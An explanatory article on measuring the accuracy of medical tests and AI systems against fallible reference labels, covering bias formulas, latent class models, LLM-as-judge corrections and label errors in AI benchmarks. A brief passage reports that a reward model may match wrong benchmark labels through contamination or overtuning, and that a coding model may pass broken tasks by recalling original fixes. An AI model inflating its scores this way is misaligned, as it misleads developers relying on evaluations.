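# The imperfect reference standard problem: evaluating AI against fallible labels

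## What goes wrong when the reference standard makes mistakes?

A diagnostic accuracy study measures how well a medical test separates people who have a condition from people who do not. Researchers run the test, called the index test, and a more trusted method, called the reference standard, on the same patients and count how often the two match. AI developers do much the same when they score a system's answers against an answer key, or its readings of X-rays against radiologists' labels. The system is the index test, and the answer key or labels are the reference standard.

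Comparing an AI's answers with a reference standard works well if the standard is always right. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) calls such a reference a gold standard, meaning that it finds every case and raises no false alarms. Gold standards are rare. *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) points out that even biopsies and autopsies can be wrong.

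When the reference contains errors, the study measures how well the index test agrees with the reference, not how accurate the test is. Agreement can be far below the true accuracy or somewhat above it, depending mainly on whether the two methods misclassify the same patients, but also on how common the condition is.

### One test, 10,000 patients

Suppose a clinic tests 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 truly have the condition, a prevalence of 10%. The index test has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning it is positive for 95% of people with the condition, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it is negative for 95% of people without it. The reference standard has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, so it misses 200 of the 1,000 people with the condition and wrongly flags 180 of the 9,000 without it.

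Assume for now that the two methods err independently. More exactly, assume conditional independence: given the truth about a patient, an error by the reference makes an error by the index test neither more nor less likely. The index test then misses 5% of the ill people whether or not the reference caught them. The results fill a two-by-two table:

| | Reference positive | Reference negative | Total |
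|---|---|---|---|
| Index positive | 769 (760 ill, 9 healthy) | 631 (190 ill, 441 healthy) | 1,400 |
| Index negative | 211 (40 ill, 171 healthy) | 8,389 (10 ill, 8,379 healthy) | 8,600 |
| Total | 980 (800 ill, 180 healthy) | 9,020 (200 ill, 8,820 healthy) | 10,000 |

A researcher without a gold standard sees the cell totals but not how many people in each cell are ill or healthy. Dividing 769 by 980 gives an apparent sensitivity of 78.5%, and dividing 8,389 by 9,020 gives an apparent specificity of 93.0%. Both are below the true 95%, sensitivity by more than 16 points. Of the 211 apparent misses, 171 are healthy people whom the index test cleared correctly and the reference flagged by mistake.

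Subtil and colleagues give the general formulas. Write $p$ for the prevalence, $Se_X$ and $Sp_X$ for the true sensitivity and specificity of the index test, and $Se_R$ and $Sp_R$ for those of the reference. Under conditional independence:

$$\text{apparent sensitivity} = \frac{p\,Se_X Se_R + (1-p)(1-Sp_X)(1-Sp_R)}{p\,Se_R + (1-p)(1-Sp_R)}$$

$$\text{apparent specificity} = \frac{p(1-Se_X)(1-Se_R) + (1-p)\,Sp_X Sp_R}{p(1-Se_R) + (1-p)\,Sp_R}$$

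The denominator of the sensitivity formula is the share of all patients whom the reference calls positive, which is made up of the ill people it catches and the healthy people it flags. The numerator is the share whom both methods call positive. Its left-hand term covers ill people whom both catch, and its right-hand term covers healthy people whom both happen to flag. In the example, the formula becomes (0.076 + 0.0009) / 0.098. The specificity formula does the same for negative results, and the left-hand term of its numerator covers ill people whom both methods miss.

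Subtracting the true values shows where the damage comes from:

$$\text{error in sensitivity} = -\frac{(1-p)(1-Sp_R)(Se_X+Sp_X-1)}{p\,Se_R + (1-p)(1-Sp_R)}$$

$$\text{error in specificity} = -\frac{p(1-Se_R)(Se_X+Sp_X-1)}{p(1-Se_R) + (1-p)\,Sp_R}$$

$Se_X+Sp_X-1$ is positive for any test that does better than guessing, so independent errors in the reference can only lower the scores. The reference's false positives (the factor $1-Sp_R$) lower apparent sensitivity, and its missed cases (the factor $1-Se_R$) lower apparent specificity. If the reference in the example still missed a fifth of all cases but had no false positives, the index test's apparent sensitivity would equal its true sensitivity of 95%, because the cases the reference detected would be a representative sample of all cases.

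### Perfect tests, copies and rare conditions

Measured against this reference, even a perfect index test would have an apparent sensitivity of 81.6% and an apparent specificity of 97.8%, because every error in the reference is counted as an error by the test. An exact copy of the reference would score 100% on both measures, even though it would miss one case in five.

How bad this gets depends on the prevalence. Keeping both methods as they are and changing only the share of ill people gives the following apparent scores:

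| Prevalence | Index test: sensitivity | Index test: specificity | Perfect test: sensitivity | Perfect test: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30.9% | 94.8% | 28.8% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 78.5% | 93.0% | 81.6% | 97.8% |
| 50% | 92.8% | 79.7% | 97.6% | 83.1% |

When a condition is rare, healthy people so outnumber ill ones that even a 2% false positive rate in the reference produces more false positives than there are real cases. At 1% prevalence, the reference flags 198 healthy people per 10,000 and only 80 ill ones. The ordinary test then appears slightly more sensitive than the perfect one. It wrongly flags 5% of those 198 healthy people, and these errors count as correct detections, while the perfect test clears all 198 and each correct result counts as a miss. For common conditions, the reference's missed cases mainly distort the tests' measured specificity instead.

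In 2025 researchers simulated this problem for hospital AI, where evaluators increasingly use large language models (LLMs) to extract labels from radiology reports and then score imaging models against those labels. The researchers generated 10,000 artificial cases at several prevalences, including 10%, 70% and 90%. They varied the sensitivity and specificity of the LLM's labels separately between 90% and 100%, gave the imaging models true accuracies in the same range, and ran 5,000 random trials per condition. Observed scores were mostly lower than the true ones, with sensitivity underestimated at low prevalence and specificity at high prevalence.

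The researchers' main example is a perfect imaging model that appears only about 53% sensitive at 10% prevalence when judged against labels with 95% specificity. That figure looks too low, because the formula gives 67% to 69%, depending on the labels' sensitivity, and gives 53% only if the labels' specificity is 90%. Even at 67% to 69%, a perfect model appears about a third less sensitive than it is. The simulation also assumed that the LLM and the imaging model err independently, which the researchers acknowledge may not hold in a real clinic.

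### When both methods make the same mistakes

Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, consider independent errors less common than correlated ones. Most tests have trouble detecting mild or early disease, and a similar-looking condition can cause false positives in several tests at once.

Subtil and colleagues handle this by adding a covariance term. Let $c_1$ be the share of ill patients whom both methods call positive, minus the share that independence predicts, and let $c_0$ be the same difference among healthy patients. Both are above zero when the methods share errors. The apparent scores then change by:

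$$\text{added to sensitivity} = \frac{p\,c_1 + (1-p)\,c_0}{p\,Se_R + (1-p)(1-Sp_R)}$$

$$\text{added to specificity} = \frac{p\,c_1 + (1-p)\,c_0}{p(1-Se_R) + (1-p)\,Sp_R}$$

Shared errors therefore push both scores up. In the running example, suppose the errors overlap as much as possible, so that the reference misses every ill patient whom the index test misses, and the index test flags every healthy patient whom the reference flags. Then $c_1$ is 0.04 and $c_0$ is 0.019, and the index test's apparent sensitivity is 100% and its apparent specificity 95.3%. With half as much covariance, they are 89.2% and 94.2%, both still below the true values. Apparent sensitivity exceeds the true 95% only when the covariance is above about 77% of its maximum, and apparent specificity does so only above about 85%.

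So one and the same test can show a sensitivity of anywhere from 78.5% to 100%, depending on an overlap that the researcher cannot observe. (It can go lower still if the two methods tend to miss different patients, which Subtil and colleagues also consider plausible for some pairs of tests.)

When a test and its reference standard share errors, the test can look better or worse than it is, because the shared errors raise its apparent accuracy while the reference's errors still lower it. *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* (Walter, Macaskill and colleagues, 2012) showed this, though some writers had assumed that shared errors always make a test look better. In the paper's example, the test and the reference both have a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and their errors have a moderate positive dependence. The study then understates sensitivity at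 low prevalence and overstates it at high prevalence, and the reverse holds for specificity. If "moderate" means a correlation of 0.4, the formulas give an apparent sensitivity of 63% at 10% prevalence and 87% at 90% prevalence.

In a whooping cough study that Kohn and colleagues discuss, an imperfect reference makes a test's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low. Of 212 patients with fits of coughing, 27 had the disease according to a combination of tests. PCR, which detects the bacterium's DNA, found 10 of them, a true sensitivity of 37%. Bacterial culture, the traditional reference, found only 8. PCR was positive in 5 of those 8, so its sensitivity measured against culture is 62.5%. Its other 5 correct positives count as false positives, which lowers its apparent specificity. Culture almost never gives false positives, so if the two tests missed cases independently, PCR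 should have been positive in about 3 of the 8. The infections that culture can detect are probably easier for PCR to detect too, although eight patients are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

An AI system and the people who label its data can also make the same errors, because they often look at the same image. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the reference was a human reading of the same image that the AI had read. Many lesions don't show up on such images. In a study of human cadavers, a single digital X-ray revealed 27% of the lesions that tissue samples confirmed. When a lesion is invisible on the image, the reader and the AI both miss it, and the study counts the AI's answer as a correct negative,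 even if the AI's output was hidden from the reader.

In the review, one commercial product family had a sensitivity of 92.3% when compared with readers of the same images, but 47.9% when compared with specialists' blinded readings of three-dimensional scans. The two evaluations also differed in size, patients and design, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the different reference standards.

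Still, training a system on a set of labels does not guarantee that it shares their errors. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) reports a study in which 51 high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with and without help from an AI classifier. The classifier had been trained on labels from the same public repository as the X-rays. Against those labels, AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. A new panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the images and found 23 of them indeterminate. On the remaining 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8% with AI help, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

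Most of the apparent benefit came from the indeterminate images, where the classifier moved students towards the repository's label. Shared errors seem a less likely explanation, because the classifier agreed with the repository on only 61% of the images where the panel disputed the repository's label, compared with 82% of the others. The panel members also agreed poorly with each other, so the experiment cannot settle which reference was closer to the truth. It does show that the same human decisions can support different conclusions about an AI tool, depending on the reference used.

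### Why regulators ask for agreement

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews diagnostic tests before they go on sale, addresses part of this problem by recommending different terms. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises manufacturers not to use "sensitivity" and "specificity" when they compare a new test with something other than a reference standard. It recommends calculating the same ratios but calling them positive percent agreement and negative percent agreement, and publishing the two-by-two table with them.

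The FDA defines a reference standard as what the medical and regulatory community considers the best available method, which is a looser requirement than a gold standard. The 2003 draft of the guidance had asked for a "perfect standard" with a negligible risk of error. Under the final version, a manufacturer can report "sensitivity" against a reference that is sometimes wrong, and that number can have all the biases described above. The FDA asks manufacturers to consult it first if the reference is wrong for more than a negligible share of patients.

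The FDA uses a worked example of 220 patients to explain why it has separate terms for agreement and accuracy. A new test and an imperfect comparison test agree on 211 of the patients, but both are wrong about 7 of those. Positive agreement is 90.9%, while the new test's true sensitivity is 86.3%. Negative agreement is 97.2%, while its true specificity is 99.4%. The FDA then quadruples the number of healthy patients and leaves both tests unchanged. Prevalence falls from 23% to 7%, and positive agreement drops to 76.8%. A manufacturer therefore cannot apply an agreement figure from one population to another without knowing how common the condition is in each.

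Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. Both a better test and a worse one will disagree with the comparison test. The FDA sees no statistical way to distinguish the two using only the comparison, and a larger study would only estimate the same biased figure more precisely. Distinguishing them requires other information, such as the comparison test's error rates or the results of further tests.

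## How can accuracy be estimated without a gold standard?

Statisticians have developed many ways to work around an imperfect reference standard. Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues (2009), in *A review of solutions for diagnostic accuracy studies*, sort them into four groups:

- If some patients have no reference result, researchers can fill in the missing results or adjust for them.
- If the reference makes errors, they can correct the accuracy figures for those errors.
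- They can build a better reference from several tests, using a fixed rule, a consensus of experts or a statistical model.
- They can stop trying to measure accuracy and check instead whether the test's results fit patients' histories, later health and response to treatment.

In their 2019 update, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found 51 statistical methods for handling missing gold standard results, seven for correcting a reference's known errors and four for combining several imperfect references. Clinical researchers had used only a few of them, possibly because the methods are complex. The 51 methods need gold standard results for at least some patients. Without any such results, researchers need to know the reference's error rates from other sources, or they need more tests.

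### Correcting for known error rates

Suppose earlier research has established how often the reference is wrong. If the index test and the reference err independently, a researcher can run the bias formulas backwards. Gart and Buck published a way to do this in 1966, and Staquet, Rozencweig and colleagues (1981) published another. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, show that the older formula simplifies to the newer one:

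$$Se_X = \frac{P(\text{both positive}) - (1-Sp_R)\,P(\text{index positive})}{P(\text{reference positive}) - (1-Sp_R)}$$

The subtractions remove the effect of the reference's false positives. Under independence, the numerator equals $p\,Se_X(Se_R+Sp_R-1)$ and the denominator equals $p(Se_R+Sp_R-1)$, so their ratio is the index test's true sensitivity, $Se_X$.

In the clinic with 10,000 patients, the index test was positive for 1,400 people, the reference for 980, and both for 769. The index test's apparent sensitivity is therefore 769/980, or 78.5%. With the reference's true specificity of 98%, the formula gives (0.0769 − 0.02 × 0.14) / (0.098 − 0.02) = 95%, which is the true sensitivity.

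The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on the assumed specificity of the reference. Assuming 99% instead of 98% gives a sensitivity of 86%, and assuming 97% gives 107%, which is impossible. The reference flags only 9.8% of patients, so one percentage point more or fewer false positives greatly changes the number of real cases among them. Correcting the index test's specificity is safer in this example, because that formula uses the reference's sensitivity, and assuming 70% instead of the true 80% moves the answer only from 95% to 96.5%.

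A researcher who gets a result above 100% can tell that an assumption is wrong, but a result of 86% looks reasonable even if one is. The wrong assumption may also be that the two tests' errors are independent. If those errors overlap half as much as possible, the formula gives a sensitivity of 108.5% even with the correct error rates.

AI developers now use a close relative of this correction. In many evaluations, a language model acts as the judge and marks another model's answers as correct or incorrect. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), by Rogan and Gladen, showed how to get from the share of people who test positive to the share who are ill. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) addresses the same problem for AI judges, with correct answers in place of ill people:

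$$\text{true share correct} = \frac{\text{share marked correct} - (1-Sp_J)}{Se_J + Sp_J - 1}$$

Here $Se_J$ is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $Sp_J$ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If these are 90% and 80% and the judge accepts 69% of a model's answers, the model's corrected accuracy is 70%. The developers estimate $Se_J$ and $Sp_J$ on a sample that humans have also graded, and they treat the human grades as correct. The corrected accuracy therefore estimates the share of answers that the human graders would accept, including the effect of their mistakes.

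Small calibration samples can make the correction very noisy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI classifier to find similar pairs of comments in different reviewers' reports on scientific papers. In the calibration sample, the classifier correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If it flagged 5% of all pairs as similar, the corrected share would be 2.2%. One more false alarm among the 94 dissimilar pairs would have lowered that to 0.9%, and one fewer would have raised it to 3.4%. The researchers' confidence intervals allow for this uncertainty. They also applied the correction to pairs of human reviewers, which the calibration sample did not include, and they describe this step as plausible but untested.

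*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing models is riskier than scoring one, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. Suppose a second model is also 70% accurate, but its wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge accepts 30% of them instead of 20%. The judge then accepts 72% of its answers overall, and correcting with the old error rates gives an estimated accuracy of 74%, which makes the second model seem four points better than the first when they are equally accurate.

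### Combining several references

When nobody knows the reference's error rates, researchers can add a second reference test and combine the two, by a rule fixed in advance, into a composite reference standard. Suppose the clinic adds another test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and all three tests err independently.

One possible rule is to count patients as ill only if both reference tests are positive. This composite produces about 4 false positives among the 9,000 healthy people but misses 360 of the 1,000 ill ones. Measured against it, the index test has an apparent sensitivity of 94.5% and an apparent specificity of 91.5%. Another rule is to count patients as ill if either test is positive. This misses only 40 ill people but flags 356 healthy ones, and the index test's apparent sensitivity falls to 70.6% while its apparent specificity rises to 94.6%.

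As with a single reference, false positives in the reference lower apparent sensitivity and missed cases lower apparent specificity, so each rule improves one estimate and worsens the other. If the errors are independent, taking sensitivity from the "both positive" rule and specificity from the "either positive" rule would put both figures within half a point of the truth. Using the "either positive" rule for both gives a less accurate sensitivity estimate than a single reference test.

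The composite must leave out the index test. If the index test is part of an "either positive" rule, everyone it flags counts as ill, so it has no false positives and its apparent specificity is 100%. If it is part of a "both positive" rule, its apparent sensitivity is 100%. Both results would hold even if the index test were a coin toss. Epidemiologists call this incorporation bias. A milder version affects discrepant analysis, in which researchers re-check only the cases where the index test and the reference disagree.

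Expert panels combine evidence more flexibly. Two or more experts look at everything known about a patient and agree on a diagnosis. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 studies that did this, most often for psychiatric conditions such as dementia. Most panels were small. Of the 63 studies that reported panel size, 29 used two experts and 18 used three. In 23 studies the experts did not see the result of the index test, but in 21 they saw all the available data, which can reintroduce incorporation bias. A panel's quality is often hard to judge because 83% of the studies left out key information about the panel's methods, and only 29 of the 81 explained how disagreements were handled. Adding experts can average out individual errors, but the panel will still be wrong if all its members misread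 an unclear scan in the same way.

### Inferring accuracy from agreement

A latent class model treats the truth about each case as unknown. It estimates the error rates of all the label sources, including the reference standard, from the pattern of agreement among those sources.

Whether accuracy can be estimated without a gold standard depends first on whether the data provide at least as many free numbers as there are unknowns. Two tests give a table with four cells, but only three can vary freely because the cells must add up to 100%. There are five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and the prevalence), so many combinations of values fit the data equally well. In general, $K$ tests give $2^K-1$ free numbers and, under conditional independence, $2K+1$ unknowns. Three tests give seven of each, so three is the minimum.

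Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate error rates with only two tests. Giving both tests to two populations with different prevalences yields six free numbers, enough to estimate the six unknowns if each test's error rates are the same in both populations and the two tests' errors are independent given true disease status. Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from 555 people in a US school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. They estimated prevalences of 2.7% and 71.7%, and found that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. An earlier study of 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis had found 3.0% and 3.3%, so the estimates look good. However, Hui and Walter thought independence was reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, and two skin tests for the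 same immune reaction don't fit that description well.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a version for several observers recording facts about the same patients. It works by repetition:

1. Guess the label of each case, for example by majority vote.
2. Score each judge against these labels to estimate the judge's error rates, and count how common each label is.
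3. Use the error rates to recalculate how likely each label is for each case, giving more weight to better judges.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The weighting can overturn a majority. If ill and healthy cases are equally common, and one judge who is right 90% of the time says "ill" while two judges who are right 70% of the time say "healthy", the odds are 9 to 5.4 in favour of "ill".

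A case with three judges shows where the information comes from. Suppose each judge is equally accurate on positive and negative cases, and call the accuracies $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$. Two independent judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement}_{12} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

which rearranges to

$$2\,\text{agreement}_{12} - 1 = (2a_1-1)(2a_2-1)$$

Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 82% of cases, and each of them agrees with Cal on 74%. The left-hand sides are then 0.64, 0.48 and 0.48. Multiplying Ann's two values and dividing by the third gives $(2a_1-1)^2 = 0.64$, so Ann is 90% accurate. The same steps give 90% for Ben and 80% for Cal. Nobody needed to know a single correct answer. (The equations also allow accuracies of 10%, 10% and 20%, so one has to assume that the judges do better than chance.)

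Now suppose all three judges are really 80% accurate, but Ann and Ben make some of the same mistakes. They are both wrong on 11% of cases, instead of the 4% expected if their errors were independent, so they agree on 82% of cases. Each agrees with Cal on 68%. The same calculation now puts Ann and Ben at 90% and Cal at 72.5%. It overestimates Ann and Ben because their shared mistakes raise their agreement rate, and it underestimates Cal, who doesn't share those mistakes. The data show no sign of the error, because these estimates reproduce all three agreement rates exactly.

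This is a serious problem if Ann and Ben are language models that learned from similar data and Cal is a human expert. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) includes a Dawid–Skene model of AI judges' verdicts, which assumes the judges err independently. It also points out that a simple measure of disagreement is zero for any unanimous panel, whether the panel is right or wrong.

The table below compares the methods on the clinic example. In the last two columns, the index test's errors overlap with those of one reference test by half the maximum possible amount, while the other reference test still errs independently. The true values are always 95%.

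| Method | Independent errors: sensitivity | Independent errors: specificity | Shared errors: sensitivity | Shared errors: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reference, uncorrected | 78.5% | 93.0% | 89.2% | 94.2% |
| One reference, corrected with its true error rates | 95.0% | 95.0% | 108.5% | 96.5% |
| Composite, both positive | 94.5% | 91.5% | 97.2% | 91.7% |
| Composite, either positive | 70.6% | 94.6% | 77.3% | 95.6% |
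| Latent class model that assumes independence | 95.0% | 95.0% | 97.5% | 96.2% |

The latent class model is fairly accurate for the index test here, overstating both figures by a few points or less. It is less accurate for the independent reference test, whose sensitivity it estimates at 72% instead of 80%.

With more tests, researchers can include shared errors in the model. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, did this with five tests for campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning, in 623 patients. Three of the tests detect the bacterium with antibodies, so they might make the same mistakes. A model that assumed the tests erred independently fitted the data badly, as did one in which all five shared errors. A model in which only the three antibody tests shared errors narrowly passed the overall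 checks, but two pairs of tests still agreed more or less often than it predicted. This model estimated the sensitivity of bacterial culture, the usual reference, at 82% (confidence interval 70% to 90%).

However, a good fit is weak evidence that the model is right. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that a wrong assumption about shared errors biases the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. With few tests, models with different assumptions can fit about equally well but give different accuracy estimates, so statistical checks may not identify the right one. Researchers then have to choose between the models using knowledge of how the tests work, as they partly did for campylobacter.

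According to a National Institutes of Health summary of their follow-up work, Albert and Dodd found that accuracy estimates hardly depend on the assumed pattern of shared errors once even a small percentage of cases have a gold-standard result. If a gold standard exists but is expensive, paying to use it on a small sample is probably better than paying for another imperfect test.

### Reporting a range

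If researchers know the reference test's error rates but not how often it and the index test are wrong on the same cases, they can still calculate the range of accuracies consistent with the data. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) derives the narrowest possible range and applies the method to BinaxNOW, a widely used rapid test for COVID-19.

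The manufacturer's study for the FDA compared BinaxNOW with PCR in 460 people who had developed symptoms within the past week. PCR was positive for 117 of them, and BinaxNOW detected 99 of these, an apparent sensitivity of 84.6%. Obradović assumes, based on earlier research, that PCR has no false positives and detects 90% of infections. The 117 people are then 90% of all those infected, so 130 were infected and PCR missed 13. BinaxNOW was positive for only 5 people with a negative PCR result, so it detected at most 5 of those 13 and possibly none. Its true sensitivity is therefore between 99/130 and 104/130, or 76% and 80%. The FDA had required an estimated sensitivity of at least 80% for emergency authorization.

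These data also show why the independence correction can fail. With the same assumptions about PCR, the correction gives a sensitivity of 84.6% and an impossible specificity of 101.8%. If the two tests missed infections independently, BinaxNOW would have caught about 11 of the 13 infections that PCR missed. Both tests use swabs, so a poor sample can cause both to miss an infection.

Obradović also analysed an independent study and concluded that the true false negative rate could be up to 3.17 times the commonly cited one for people with symptoms and up to 4.59 times for people without. The cited rate, 8.3%, came from interim results of the manufacturer's study, and the final apparent rate was 15.4%. Most of the difference therefore comes from comparing different groups of patients. Within each group, PCR's errors make the true rate between 1.06 and 1.55 times the apparent one, which is still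 large enough to matter to someone deciding whether to trust a negative result.

The range can be wider. In the clinic example, the index test's sensitivity could be anywhere from 58.9% to 96.9%, even if the researcher knows the reference's error rates exactly, because the index test might have caught all or none of the 200 ill people the reference misses and flagged all or none of the 180 healthy people the reference flags.

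Researchers can narrow the range with further assumptions. One that Obradović considers is that when the reference misses an infection, the index test is more likely to miss it than to catch it. This is plausible for two swab tests, and it roughly halves the range for people without symptoms. In the clinic example, though, the assumption is false, and it would lower the top of the range to 86.9%, below the true value of 95%.

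The same method works for an AI classifier and a set of imperfect labels, as long as someone can estimate how often the labels are wrong. But Obradović proves that a single study of this kind can sometimes show that the index test beats the reference on sensitivity or specificity, but never on both.

An AI judge's error rates can depend on what the agent it is grading did during a task, so developers cannot in general measure them on one agent and apply them to another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends correcting a score only if the calibration sample covers the agent in question and the judge's verdicts are informative, and reporting a range otherwise. It also recommends auditing a random sample of the agent's work. The researchers have not yet tried the full procedure on real agent evaluations with live AI judges.

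## What do wrong labels do to AI training and AI scores?

Developers use labels first to train a model and then to score it. The harm from wrong labels depends largely on whether the errors are random or systematic.

Suppose radiologists label X-rays for fractures and, through lapses of attention, get a random 20% wrong. If a kind of image is common in the training data, about 80% of its labels are right, so a model that learns the most common label for each kind of image learns the right one. The errors average out less well for rare images. If one type of fracture appears only three times, there is a 10% chance that most of its labels are wrong. Large models can also memorise individual examples, including those with wrong labels.

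Now suppose the radiologists make no random errors but always miss hairline fractures, which appear in 10% of the images. More training data doesn't help, because every image with a hairline fracture has the same wrong label, and the model learns to label those images healthy. If the radiologists also label the test images, this model matches their labels and scores 100%, while a model that also detected hairline fractures would score 90%.

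### Finding wrong labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. According to a summary in *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), a few percent more errors can reverse the ranking of two models. Correcting the labels could favour smaller models, possibly because larger ones had learned more of the systematic errors.

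Checking every label by hand is expensive. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, instead searched for labels that strong models reject. They collected answers from 114 models on about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. Some items are factual multiple-choice questions, and others ask which of several AI responses is best. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, gives the probability that a model of ability $\theta$ matches the answer key:

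$$P(\text{match}) = c + \frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the item's difficulty, $a$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, $c$ is the probability that a very weak model matches the key, and $d$ is the same probability for a very strong model. On a sound item, $d$ should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with $d$ fixed at 1 and once with $d$ fixed at 0, and flagged the items where $d = 0$ fitted better. On those items, stronger models tend to match the key less often.

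This method flagged 874 items. Excluding items with no single best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious were mislabelled. Of all 874, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items, which is still roughly 500. However, these figures come from GPT-5.4, which weighed the judgements of several strong models, not from a full human review. Disagreement between strong models and the answer key both raised the flags and helped to confirm them, so mistakes that strong models share would make the method look more precise than it is.

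Some of the errors are obvious. In one benchmark, the response labelled as better states that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan. In another, a model has to pick the better of two solutions to a geometry problem, but both give the correct answer of 37 degrees. Many errors came from rules benchmark builders used to generate labels automatically. Others came from older benchmarks whose labels the builders copied without checking.

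Six of the 114 models were reward models, which developers use to score other models' responses during training. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the labels on flagged preference items 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Its training data may have included benchmark items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks. It may also have learned the same shortcuts that the labelling rules use. Skywork has not released the training data, so Land and Bikel could not tell these explanations apart. In each case, reproducing wrong labels raises the model's benchmark score, and developers who choose it for that score may pass the errors on to the models they train with it.

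### How common are wrong answer keys?

Some newer, harder benchmarks have error rates far above 3.3%. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

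SWE-Bench Pro tests whether models can make changes to real software. It has 731 public tasks and uses hidden tests to check whether a model's code is correct. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of these tasks, in which an automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Experienced engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. In one task, the instructions specify one leading space, but the hidden tests require two. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

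The best model passes 80.3% of the tasks, but the agents counted only 72.6% of them as sound, and the engineers only 65.9%. Even if the model passes every sound task, it must also pass at least 28% of the broken ones by the agents' count, or 42% by the engineers'.

One reason is that some broken tasks are too easy, because their hidden tests check so little of the requested feature that incomplete fixes pass. But the agents put only 4.1% of the benchmark in this category and the engineers 9.4%, which is too few to account for the extra 7.7 or 14.4 percentage points. So the model must also be passing some tasks that have overly strict tests or poor instructions. It may guess the missing requirements from the surrounding code, or it may remember the original fix, since many of the tasks come from public software projects. Reviewers may also have called some tasks broken when they are only hard.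 Such a benchmark can therefore contain both false failures and false passes, and readers can't tell from the overall score how many there are of each.

### Checking only the disagreements

One way to fix a faulty answer key is to re-check the questions that a good model gets "wrong". Medical researchers tried the same approach with tests for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection.

Laboratories traditionally diagnosed chlamydia by growing the bacterium in cell culture. As with whooping cough, culture rarely gives false positives but misses many infections, partly because the bacteria have to survive transport to the laboratory. In the 1990s, new tests that amplify the bacterium's DNA found infections that culture had missed, but these detections counted as false positives when judged against culture.

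Researchers responded with discrepant analysis, in which they re-tested only the disputed samples, often with a second DNA test, and took the new result as the truth. This corrects some errors in the reference, but Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, point out that the resulting sensitivity and specificity are always higher than the uncorrected ones. Re-testing a disputed sample either leaves the index test's result as an error or turns it into a success. If both tests are wrong about the same patient, they agree, so nobody re-tests the sample and the shared error still counts as a success.

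How misleading it is to re-test only the disagreements depends on the test that settles them. In the clinic with 10,000 patients, the index test and the reference disagree about 842 people. Re-testing those people with a perfect test would give a sensitivity of 96.0% and a specificity of 95.1%, both close to the true 95%. If the re-test made exactly the same mistakes as the index test, both figures would be 100%. A second DNA test would give figures in between, because a contaminated sample can cause the same error in both DNA tests.

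In 1998, the FDA convened several of its advisory panels to discuss how manufacturers should handle such disagreements, and its later draft guidance gave special attention to the problems of discrepant analysis. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, a 2019 review, warns that recent accuracy estimates for chlamydia and gonorrhoea tests on vaginal swabs may still be too high for this reason.

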